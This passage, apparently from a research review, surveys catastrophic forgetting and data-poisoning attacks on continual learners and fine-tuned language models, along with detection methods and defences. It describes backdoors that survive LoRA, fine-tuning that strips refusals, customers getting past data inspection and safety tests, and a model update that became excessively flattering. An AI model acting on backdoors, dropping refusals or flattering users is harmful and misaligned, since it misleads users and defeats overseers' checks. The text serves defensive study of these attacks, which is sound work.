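$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

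where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities for each possible answer to prompt $x$ and $\pi$ gives the fine-tuned model's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which is zero when they agree everywhere.

RL tends to keep this number small because the model trains only on answers it already gives. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, which the model gives 50% and 10% of the time, and it is wrong the other 40%. Dropping the wrong answers and rescaling gives 83% and 17%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the closest fully correct distribution to the original, with a divergence of 0.51. An SFT dataset that always gives the rarer answer would pull the model to a divergence of 2.30. (The proof and these figures use $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, with the two models swapped. The version above becomes infinite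 if the new model never gives an answer that the old one sometimes gave.)

The researchers tested the idea on a small network that had learned to classify digits and clothing and was then trained to tell odd digits from even ones. A quadratic curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variance in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight changes, weighted by Fisher information as in EWC, explained 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%. In the small network, the researchers could also work out which correct labels required the smallest divergence. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL.

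Chen and colleagues also attribute the advantage to training on the model's own answers. Removing RL's usual penalty on drift made little difference in most of their experiments, and SFT caused little forgetting when the model wrote fresh training answers at the start of each epoch. But they found the divergence did not always predict forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) gives a clearer counterexample, in which an RL model retained more of the old task than an SFT model despite a larger divergence.

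Luo and colleagues argue that researchers have been measuring the divergence on the wrong prompts. They prove that the expected score on an old task changes by at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}}\,,$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens (short pieces of text), and $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ is the average divergence per token on the old task's prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the loss to 10 points. At 0.01 the limit is 100 points, so the bound rules nothing out.

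The divergence on new prompts is therefore a good guide only if the old prompts resemble them. The penalty on drift in the table above also uses only new prompts. It improved final accuracy on the 4-billion-parameter model, but Luo and colleagues report no consistent benefit across three model sizes. An attacker would want data that changes the model's answers a lot on old prompts but barely on new ones, and the divergence on new prompts would not reveal the change on old ones.

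The theory also doesn't guarantee that RL protects old capabilities. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models old and new behaviour as two peaks of a probability distribution. SFT on new data alone eventually removes the old peak, while the RL objective keeps it. But that objective's target already includes the old behaviour, so the analysis partly assumes the result. In a similar simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL kept more of the old behaviour than SFT only if the model had separate peaks for old and new behaviour. With a single peak, RL lost more.

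The order of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) may also matter. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changed the weights in every layer much more than RL did, and suggests that this is why SFT after RL can overwrite what the model learned from RL.

Someone who supplies SFT data dictates the exact text the model learns to produce, while someone who supplies only prompts or ratings for RL can mainly strengthen or weaken answers the model already gives. The RL restriction probably limits an attacker, but none of these experiments included dishonest rewards, so they don't show by how much.

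### Full and low-rank updates

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a $d \times d$ weight matrix, the correction is the product of a $d \times r$ matrix and an $r \times d$ matrix, where $r$ is small. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 8$, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers per matrix instead of 16.8 million, and the correction can have at most eight independent directions.

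LoRA can reduce forgetting considerably. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base, an older model that classifies text rather than generating it, on a sequence of language tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But final average accuracy was lower with LoRA (59.5% versus 64.5%), so the LoRA model must have learned the tasks much less well initially.

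LoRA doesn't always prevent forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA improved a model on its new task but substantially reduced its performance in the original domain. Even a low-rank update can do serious harm if it moves the weights far along a single direction of high curvature.

When LoRA preserves a model's earlier behaviour, it can also preserve behaviour that an attacker planted. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on a new task tends to weaken a backdoor planted earlier, while LoRA often leaves it working. The same conflict between retaining earlier learning and removing backdoors arises with continual learning methods for image classifiers.

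### Repeated knowledge editing

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a model, such as the name of a company's chief executive, by computing a small change to a few weight matrices. Each edit is effectively a task with one example. People who make these edits usually check that the new fact works and that a few unrelated facts haven't changed, so gradual damage to everything else can go unnoticed.

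In 2024, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli studied long sequences of such edits made with two well-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. As the edits accumulated, the models gradually forgot earlier edits and became worse at other tasks. Then they abruptly collapsed and were no longer useful.

The second-order expansion gives a rough estimate of how small edits accumulate. If 100 edits of equal size move the weights in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up, and the old loss rises about 100 times as much as after one edit. If all 100 push in the same direction, the total move is 100 times as long and the loss rises 10,000 times as much, though the expansion stops being accurate when the total move is large. An attacker who could submit corrections to an automatic editing system would prefer edits that all push in the same direction, but the collapse in these experiments happened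 without an attacker.

### Whether the capability is gone

A language model can fail a test on information it still retains. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

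To find out whether the knowledge had survived, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of the test questions correctly when retrained after those 150 steps, and 96% when retrained at the end of the new task. The retraining questions didn't contain the test answers, so the model must have kept them. The researchers conclude that it had lost "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question.

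Llama 3 8B showed similar swings when trained on an existing sequence of eight tasks. Its accuracy on old tasks sometimes fell to zero and then rose again during later training. A single low score in the middle of a sequence is therefore weak evidence of lasting damage.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, propose a mechanism, using a small model that stores facts as pairs of keys and answers. The key of fact $i$ is

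$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i ,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ belongs to fact $i$ alone, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. While the model trains on new facts, its internal representation $h_a$ of an old fact $a$ changes at a rate of about

$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta ,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal on the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact. All their representations therefore shift together towards the new answers, and the model stops giving the old ones. But the representations keep their positions relative to each other, so the information is still there.

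The shift can later reverse because a normalisation layer keeps the overall size of each representation fixed, so a large common shift leaves little room for the details that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned the details of the new facts, the shift interferes with them, and further training shrinks it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each old fact accumulate and slowly erase it.

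Palit and colleagues then tested this in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, using facts it had recalled correctly before fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as it learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. When they fine-tuned it on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. They suggest this is because the kind of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful for the new task, but they note that the two datasets also differ in other ways.

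Much of the loss was reversible without retraining. Subtracting the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix, the part that acts along one direction, restored most of the lost facts in both experiments, but also removed some of the new ones. Subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. An operator who had kept the old weights could try the same repair without any old data. The result also confirms that low-rank updates offer no guarantee against forgetting, since a rank-one change in each matrix was enough to hide most of what the model lost.

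### Loss of refusals

Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of its other skills. Later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals, as it can any earlier capability. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples removed most refusals from Llama 2, whose weights are public, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless datasets also weakened refusals, but less.

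Zheng and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with Llama 2 7B Chat. They measured safety as the share of harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, that did not get a harmful answer. Training on ten examples lowered this score from 100% to 0%. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful requests and trained the damaged model on those refusals, which raised the score to about 99%.

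Ten examples probably could not erase and then rebuild what the original safety training had taught, so the model had probably kept most of it. But the score alone doesn't prove this, because a model that refuses every request would also get 100%. A full test of recovery would include harmless requests that the model should answer.

More recent evidence on harmless data comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained models on tasks unrelated to safety. They included two safety tests because fine-tuning often erodes safe behaviour. Their SFT models lost between 6 and 39 points on average across all tests other than the trained task, including the safety tests, but these averages don't show how much of the loss came from safety. The near-zero averages for RL could likewise hide a loss of refusals if other scores rose. Shenfeld and colleagues tested their language models on general skills, knowledge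 and truthfulness, but none of their benchmarks directly tests refusals.

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can screen the customer's data, test the finished model and filter its answers. Screening for harmful text can't prevent all of the damage, because harmless data can cause it too. Halawi, Wei and colleagues showed in 2024, using GPT-4, that a determined customer could get past both data inspection and safety tests. If the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model without these checks.

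### Attacks and deployed systems

Fine-tuning that removes refusals is the closest equivalent in language models to a targeted forgetting attack on an image classifier. There seems to be no published experiment in which an attacker used a new task to make a generative language model forget any other chosen skill or body of knowledge. The backdoor experiments on repeatedly fine-tuned language models test whether a planted rule survives, not whether an attacker can cause forgetting.

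There also appears to be no public record of an outsider using training data to make a deployed language model forget something. The nearest known incident was an accident. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. This suggests that ordinary user feedback can contribute to the loss of a desirable behaviour. Nobody is known to have manipulated the ratings, and the company didn't measure the loss as forgetting between tasks.

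Expectations about most other attacks on language models therefore rest on analogy with image classifiers, and some attacks should carry over better than others. Label flipping has an obvious counterpart in supervised fine-tuning, where a data supplier could include fluent wrong answers to questions the model used to answer correctly. BrainWash and PACOL are harder to adapt because they rely on small changes to pixels. A word can't change by 10%, so an attacker would have to replace whole words, which a reader might notice. Delayed forgetting through a poisoned generator would work only if the operator replays model-written text, and learning blockers have had mixed results even on images.

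Pretraining may also make language models more resilient, as it did the image networks of Lanzillotta and colleagues, and much of the apparent loss in the language model experiments was reversible. But a language model has far more capabilities than an operator can test after every update, so an attacker could target one that goes untested.

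## Detecting a harmful task

Detection can mean finding the individual examples that an attacker altered, deciding whether a whole task is poisoned, or noticing that an old capability has got worse, whatever the cause. Meeting one of these goals often doesn't meet the others. An ordering attack harms old tasks without poisoning any examples, so a search for altered examples will miss it. A backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs intact, so monitoring that accuracy may not reveal it. A benign task can cause more forgetting than a weak attack, so forgetting alone doesn't show that a task is poisoned.

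An operator can delete bad examples and keep the rest, but has to remove a bad task as a whole. If an update harms an important capability, undoing it may be justified even if nobody attacked the system.

### Why the usual checks fail

The obvious way to detect a harmful task is to test the model on old data, but Han and colleagues assume that the operator no longer has that data because of memory limits and privacy rules. Under that assumption, the operator can examine only the new task's data.

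Operators usually set aside part of the new task's dataset for validation, so if an attacker corrupted the whole dataset, the validation data is corrupted in the same way. In Pawlak and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, validation and test accuracy were almost the same for clean tasks but differed under attack. An operator without independent test data can't see this gap, and can't tell whether a middling score is suspicious, because nobody knows in advance how hard a new task will be.

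*Unlearnable examples* cause the same problem. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) defines them partly by the fact that a model trained on them scores very low on clean test data but high on validation data with the same kind of noise.

Outlier filters look for examples that differ from the rest, so they assume that most of the data is clean. If every image in a task is blurred, blur is normal and a stray sharp image is the outlier. Filters can also miss a small amount of poison if each example looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset. With anomaly detectors set to flag 2% of the data, most configurations found none of the poison, while flagging examples at random would have found about two. (The poison in this case served to extract private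 data, not to cause forgetting.)

Some defences compare the data or the model with a small reference set that the operator trusts. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how well such defences work when that set contains poisoned images. When one of the set's 100 images was backdoored, a leading detector caught 3.11% of poisoned images, down from 99.95%. I-BAU, which repairs backdoored models, normally reduced the backdoor's success rate to 12.6%, but the rate stayed at 81.8% when 8 of the set's 1,000 images were poisoned.

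Human inspection doesn't reliably identify poisoned examples. People were good at spotting examples with changed labels but still missed some. When the attacker had altered only the images, they did little better than random selection. Zeng and colleagues propose splitting the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, which tends to separate clean examples from poisoned ones. Their method selected entirely clean reference sets under a wide range of attacks, but it can't do so for a fully poisoned task because there are no clean examples to select.

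### Comparing the model before and after a task

Pawlak and colleagues designed a detector for whole tasks that needs no old data. It works as follows:

1. Save the model's weights, then train on the new task.
2. Run the new task's data through the saved model and the trained one, and average the activations in each layer.
3. Measure the distance between the two averages in each layer, and keep a running total from the first layer to the last.
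4. Plot the running total against the layer number and measure the angle of the line from its first point to its last.
5. If the angle exceeds a threshold, restore the saved weights and skip the task.

To set the threshold, the operator picks an early task they assume is clean, trains on it several times with different random seeds, and takes, for instance, the largest angle.

Suppose a network has five layers and the distances after a clean task are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The running total rises from 0.2 to 1.7, or by 1.5 over four steps, which gives an angle of about 21°. If a poisoned task produces distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, the total rises by 3.2 and the angle is about 39°. For $L$ layers with distances $v_1, \dots, v_L$, the angle is

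$$\arctan\!\left(\frac{v_2+\dots+v_L}{L-1}\right),$$

so it contains the same information as the average distance in all layers after the first. (The published algorithm is ambiguous about whether it computes one distance per layer, but a running total makes sense only if it does.)

The paper calls its method a comparison of "task vectors", which it defines as differences between a model's weights, but its algorithm compares activations. This matters because activations depend on the inputs, which here come from the supplier under suspicion. The detector measures how much training changed the network's response to the new data, which may be a poor guide to how much its response to old data changed. A clean but unusual task could trigger an alarm, and an attack that harms old tasks without much changing the response to the new data could go undetected.

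The tests covered only CIFAR-100 and the paper's own two attacks, uniform corruption and the false cue. The threshold came from a reference task, the second in the sequence, and the poisoned task was always the fourth. Both had ten classes, which is partly why Pawlak and colleagues chose that reference task. An operator whose tasks vary in size would probably need several thresholds. The method also depends on the reference task being clean, since a poisoned one could raise the threshold for every later task.

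### False alarms

The paper describes its test set as 92% clean tasks and 8% poisoned ones, but the accuracy figures in its appendix fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, which is 31% poisoned. For example, with the largest clean angle as the threshold, the detector classified 97.8% of clean tasks correctly and caught 80% of the uniformly corrupted ones. Those rates correspond to 44 of 45 and 16 of 20, or 60 of 65 overall, which matches the reported overall accuracy of 92.3%.

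The table converts the published percentages into counts. The last two columns give the calculated share of alarms that would be false if 8% of tasks were poisoned.

| Threshold | Clean tasks flagged (of 45) | Uniform corruption caught (of 20) | False cue caught (of 20) | False alarms, uniform | False alarms, false cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | 1 | 16 | 12 | 24% | 30% |
| 90th percentile | 1 | 17 | 14 | 23% | 27% |
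| Largest minus interquartile range | 4 | 19 | 14 | 52% | 59% |
| 75th percentile | 9 | 19 | 16 | 71% | 74% |

The first row can be worked out from an example of 1,000 tasks, of which 80 are poisoned with uniform corruption. The detector catches 64 of them and also flags one in 45 of the 920 clean tasks, or about 20, so about 20 of the 84 alarms are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 tasks were poisoned, it would catch 8 and raise 22 false alarms, so almost three quarters of all alarms would be false. An operator with mostly honest suppliers should expect a proportion closer to this.

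These figures are also uncertain because they rest on one false alarm among 45 clean tasks. A 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from below 0.1% to about 12%. If the rate were 12% and 8% of tasks were poisoned, 63% of the alarms would be false even for the easier attack. It therefore seems better to inspect a task that raises an alarm than to reject it automatically.

### Rolling back

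Restoring the saved weights may not remove every effect of a poisoned task, because a continual learner may keep more than weights. The task can also leave examples in a replay buffer, alter the importance values that EWC uses, or train a generator that later supplies replayed images. A rollback has to restore all of these. In the delayed attack of Kang and colleagues, the poison is in the generator, so restoring only the classifier wouldn't help.

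If the harm appears one task later, an operator who kept only the most recent copy of the model has no clean version to return to. Several copies of a small network take little storage, but each copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at two bytes per parameter.

If the operator skips a task, the model doesn't learn the new classes. An attacker who only wanted to keep the model from learning them succeeds whether the operator skips the task or trains on it, unless the operator finds another source of data.

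### Retained tests of old capabilities

The most direct way to detect harm to an old capability is to keep a test for it and run that test after every update. The same test can catch harm from poisoned data, a bad task order or ordinary forgetting. Storing a few hundred test examples is much easier than storing a full training set, although privacy rules may forbid keeping even those.

Software developers already do something similar, though neither example here involved an attacker. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of important test cases, including past failures, whenever the model changes, and using the results to help decide whether to accept the update or roll it back. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, uses a stored test set with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later changes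 to the set. It also checks whether the classifier still behaves properly on altered versions of each input. Across three ordinary model updates, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, including some that standard accuracy figures did not show.

Average accuracy can hide forgetting if the model gains as many correct answers as it loses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts the questions a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. It also corrects for guessing, which matters a lot in multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions, both before and after training, will appear to forget roughly 19 of them, because the probability of guessing right and then wrong on each question is 0.25 × 0.75.

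#### Setting a tolerance

If a model gets a few questions wrong that it used to get right, that is not evidence of an attack, because scores vary even without one. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that language models often switched between right and wrong answers to the same question during ordinary fine-tuning. For up to 25% of the questions in a benchmark, the model was right at some point in training but wrong at the end.

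The size of the test limits how small a drop in accuracy it can detect. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3 points with 100 questions and about 1 point with 1,000. Using the same questions before and after training makes the comparison more precise. Suppose accuracy on 400 questions falls from 90% to 85% because 8% of the answers change from right to wrong and 3% change from wrong to right. The standard error of the drop is then 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 points if the two tests had used different sets of 400 questions.

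To measure the variation from training, the operator can train on trusted tasks several times with different seeds and record how much each old capability declines. If the average loss is 4 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, a tolerance of 7 points is two standard deviations above the average. With normally distributed losses, about 2.3% of clean updates would exceed it. But an operator who tests 20 unrelated capabilities at this tolerance would get at least one false alarm in 37% of clean updates. Raising the tolerance to three standard deviations above the average, or 8.5 points, cuts this to about 3%, but the operator would then miss smaller losses.

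Forgetting depends so much on how tasks overlap that repeating a single trusted task probably understates the normal variation, and it would be better to use several different ones. Even then, a task submitted without malicious intent may exceed the tolerance if it conflicts with an old one. The alarm would then correctly warn of harm even though there was no attack.

#### What retained tests miss

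A test right after the poisoned task would miss the kind of delayed forgetting that Kang and colleagues caused. Testing after every task would catch the forgetting, but defenders would likely suspect the supplier of the latest task rather than the supplier of the poisoned one.

Tests on clean data also miss backdoors, because the inputs don't contain the trigger. Scanners that search for triggers may help, though an attacker who knows which scanner the operator uses can train the model to evade it.

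Tests of old capabilities can't detect a loss of plasticity or the loss of a skill that nobody thought to test. The operator should keep at least some of the tests secret, since an attacker who knows them all could target whatever they don't cover.

### Many suppliers at once

In federated learning, the operator never sees the clients' data, but the clients can test the model themselves. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), the clients check each new version of the shared model on their own data and look for suspicious changes in its performance on individual classes. On two image datasets, this method detected existing backdoor attacks with a reported accuracy of 100% and a false-positive rate below 5%. The operator of a continual learner could similarly ask the suppliers of earlier tasks to keep their data and run the old tests themselves.

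A filter may remove most of the malicious updates in each round, but the effects of those it misses accumulate over a long training run and reinforce the same false rule in the model. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) call this "backdoor leakage" in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. With only 3% of clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defence they tested.

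Shadow learning, a defence against backdoor attacks, trains two models. The main model learns from all clients and probably acquires the backdoor. The second model learns only from clients that pass an outlier filter, and its training stops early, before it can learn the backdoor from the few malicious clients that got through. If the main model gives an input the attacker's suspected target label, the second model makes the final decision. When the data distribution for that label changes, the defence trains a new second model from scratch.

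On handwritten characters, with 15% of clients malicious, the backdoor worked 0.7% of the time, compared with at least 98.7% under the other defences. On CIFAR-10, it worked 1.4% of the time, compared with 75.8% under the best alternative defence. When 45% of clients were malicious, the CIFAR-10 figure rose to 18.7%.

These results don't apply directly to task interference. Wang and colleagues consider only backdoors and assume that fewer than half of the clients in any round are malicious, whereas a single hostile supplier may provide a whole task. They also distinguish their setting from continual learning, because their model only has to do well on current data. Their proof that shadow learning keeps a model from learning the backdoor covers only a simplified setting. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) includes a theoretical treatment of a different defence,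 task-to-task verification.

### Auditing fine-tuned language models

The operator of a language model can compare the answers of the original and fine-tuned versions on many tasks. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this comparison to find attacks that insert a chosen word, phrase or kind of item into the model's answers on one task, such as writing short verse. The method first ranks 141 candidate tasks by how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. For the top three tasks, it samples answers from both models and looks for wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

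The audit named the correct task for 56 of 108 poisoned models. Many of the failures were on attacks that had hardly worked. The audit succeeded for 45 of the 53 models that produced the attacker's content at least 60% of the time. It flagged one of 30 clean models.

Changed outputs alone were a poor sign of poisoning because honest fine-tuning changes them too. The poisoned task ranked first for only 12 of the 108 models. In a smaller test with 12 poisoned models, increasing the number of honest training tasks from 20 to 40 or 100 reduced the correct reports from 8 to at most 2. The method looks for content that an attack has added. Detecting forgetting would require looking for correct answers that have disappeared, and therefore knowing what those answers are.

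Loss of refusals is closer to forgetting. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave a language model access to the fine-tuning data and to the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it to score the risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight attacks that bypass safeguards and five benign fine-tuned models, with 20 audits of each. With all its tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. With only a standard benchmark of harmful requests, it detected 19.4%, because some of the attacked models misbehave only if the request is in a secret code or contains a trigger. The auditor could often work out the code or trigger from the training data.

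The 56.2% detection rate is fragile because a 1% false positive rate on 100 benign audits allows only one false positive. With a threshold that allowed none, detection fell to 6.2%. Some benign fine-tuning had also accidentally weakened the model's safeguards, so some of the false positives are cases of real harm, though no attacker caused it.

Researchers disagree about whether examining a model's internal activations helps detect a harmful task. *CANARY* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning leaves a recognisable pattern in a model's hidden states before it affects the text, even when only 1% of the training examples are poisoned. Sun and colleagues found that using internal activations to identify the poisoned task worked no better than using outputs alone. The two findings may be compatible, because detecting that a model has been contaminated is a different problem from identifying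 which task the attacker chose.

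## Limiting the damage, and what can be proved

Some poisoned tasks will get past any detector, so an operator also needs a learner that suffers little damage when it trains on one. Most protections come from ordinary continual learning research, and researchers have tested only some of them against an attacker.

### A stronger penalty

Raising $\lambda$, the penalty strength in regularisation-based methods, looks like an obvious defence, because bad data should do less harm to a model that learns less from it.

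Abbasi and colleagues tested this with EWC on CIFAR-100. They trained models on nine tasks at several fixed values of $\lambda$ and then used BrainWash to poison the tenth task, without telling the attacker the value. The attack increased forgetting and lowered average accuracy at every value, including the one that worked best on clean data. Higher values weakened the attack slightly but greatly reduced overall accuracy.

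The two-weight example shows where this drawback comes from. When the new input is the same as the old one but the target changes from 1 to 2, EWC's first weight settles at $(2+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | First weight | Old task's loss | New task's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The last row is a good result if the new target is false, but if the right answer really has changed from 1 to 2, the model has failed to learn it. The penalty is the same in both cases.

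Pawlak and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased the accuracy lost to their attack from 3.1 to 7.1 points on earlier tasks but reduced it from 12.6 to 7.4 points on later ones. The test presumably used the false cue on CIFAR-100 with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), because the figures at $\lambda = 10$ match their main results for that setting.

Each of these figures compares an attacked run with a clean run at the same $\lambda$. With a weak penalty, the clean run forgets more of the earlier tasks, so the attack has less accuracy to remove. A model can therefore lose more accuracy to the attack and still end up more accurate. At $\lambda = 10$, accuracy on earlier tasks was 30.6% on clean data and 23.5% after the attack. The attacked model at $\lambda = 1$ could have exceeded 23.5% only if its clean accuracy had been above 26.6%.

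LwF's penalty may also add to the harm on earlier tasks, because after the poisoned task it preserves damaged outputs too. Later tasks probably benefit from a high $\lambda$ because it limits how much the false cue can change the features they build on.

These results are compatible with those for BrainWash because EWC restrains the weights, while LwF restrains outputs on images that the attacker supplies. Abbasi and colleagues also measured forgetting right after the poisoned task, whereas Pawlak and colleagues measured accuracy two tasks later. In both experiments, only a setting that freezes the model would remove the risk completely.

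### A memory of clean examples

Pawlak and colleagues also gave the learner a buffer of 2,000 stored images and repeated their attacks. They tested ordinary fine-tuning with replay and GDumb, a method that trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone. The table gives final accuracy on the poisoned task, in per cent, and the largest loss on earlier or later tasks under either attack, in points. (The values marked "about" follow from the published averages.)

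| Method and dataset | Poisoned task: clean | All classes blurred | False cue | Largest loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 | 74.8 | 0.0 | about 35 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 0.1 |
| GDumb, CIFAR-10 | 68.0 | 0.9 | 34.4 | none |
| GDumb, CIFAR-100 | 21.5 | about 1 | about 13 | none |

The buffer removed the harm to other tasks almost completely, by making sequential training more like joint training.

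Accuracy on the poisoned classes was lower with a replay buffer than without one. When the attacker blurred both classes of the CIFAR-10 task, LwF, which has no buffer, still recognised 39.9% of their test images, while fine-tuning with replay recognised none. Average accuracy over all five tasks fell by 14.5 points with the buffer and by 2.7 points with LwF. The learner with the buffer still ended with higher average accuracy, at 64.6% against 57.8%, because it had started much higher.

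GDumb carries no weights over from one stage to the next, so a poisoned task can affect it only through the buffer. But discarding the weights lowers its accuracy. On clean CIFAR-100, GDumb averaged 20.4%, compared with 47.4% for fine-tuning with replay.

All these results assume that the attacker poisons only one task, which guarantees that the buffer contains only clean images when that task arrives. Pawlak and colleagues call this guarantee unrealistic. An attacker who supplied data for an earlier task could have put mislabelled or triggered examples in the buffer. A clean buffer also protects less well against an attacker who optimises the poison. BrainWash caused some extra forgetting in replay methods even when the attacker couldn't read their buffers.

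### Frozen parameters and projected updates

Parameter isolation offers a stronger guarantee for old tasks. If training can't change any number that an old task's answers depend on, those answers stay the same even when the new data is poisoned. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the attacker.

The guarantee holds only if the frozen values include the running statistics of any batch normalisation layers. If the system has to infer which task an input belongs to, training on new data can still disrupt that step and send old inputs to the wrong parameters. Freezing also preserves whatever an attacker has already planted. Guo and colleagues' latent backdoor still worked on 82% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with XdG, although XdG only separates the tasks' units and doesn't freeze them.

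Freezing parameters has drawbacks for later learning. A network that adds parameters for each task keeps growing, while one of fixed size eventually runs out of free parameters. Training on benign later tasks also can't improve or correct the frozen parameters.

Gradient projection lets tasks share parameters but removes the harmful part of each update. In a linear model, it blocks all weight changes along the directions the old task uses. In the two-weight example, projection allows changes only to the second weight. When the new input is the same as the old one but has a false target, neither weight changes, so the old loss stays at 0 instead of rising to 0.25 as it did with EWC.

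The same argument works layer by layer in a deep network. If the update to the first layer doesn't change its response to old inputs, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on to the output. But this requires a record of every direction that the old data uses in every layer. Practical methods usually store only the main directions, so updates along the others can still do some harm.

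Each task also uses up directions that later tasks might need. The digit pairs in Störk's experiments used about 2 of 300 feature directions each, so there would be room for about 150 such tasks. An attacker could try to use up the directions early by supplying very varied images. This would damage later learning while leaving every old task intact.

Abbasi and colleagues list several isolation and projection methods but attack none of them. There seems to be no published test of a forgetting attack like BrainWash on a learner with either guarantee. The case for these methods therefore rests on the mathematics, which is sound for old tasks but gives no reassurance about new ones.

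### Training with an attacker in mind

Umer and Polikar named a defence against backdoors as future work in 2021 and again in 2022, then published one in 2023, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*. According to Pawlak and colleagues, this and the federated defence of Wang and colleagues were the only proposed defences for continual learning at the time, and both address only backdoors. A backdoor defence can look for a trigger or try to make it ineffective, but an attack that erases an old task has no trigger at test time.

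Pawlak and colleagues add that robust training and methods for inspecting or cleaning a trained model might be adapted to continual learning, but that nobody had evaluated them in that setting. They conclude that no off-the-shelf defence exists.

Some newer work uses adversarial methods for a different purpose. In AdvCL, the method of Liu and colleagues, the learner looks for the small change $\Delta$ to a text's embedding, its numerical representation inside the model, that raises the loss most:

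$$\Delta^\star = \arg\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(E(x)+\Delta),\,y\big).$$

It then trains the model to give the right answer $y$ despite the change, which should make the loss flatter around each example. The method also trains on texts whose embeddings it has shifted towards the previous task's average representation. A penalty stops representations from clustering too tightly around the current task's average.

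With all three parts of AdvCL, backward transfer (BWT) on Llama 3.2 3B rose from −2.1 to +0.4, and the final average score rose from 55.2 to 56.6. The test sets were so small that the gain in the average could be due to chance. These results concern ordinary forgetting on data that had not been poisoned. If the answers in a new task were false, AdvCL would probably teach the model to give them more reliably.

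### Poisoning as a game

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan (2026) ask when any method that penalises weight changes can be proved to work. They model poisoning as a zero-sum game, in which every gain for the attacker is an equal loss for the defender. At each task, the defender chooses the penalty and the attacker chooses how to alter the data.

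The learner's update at task $t$ is

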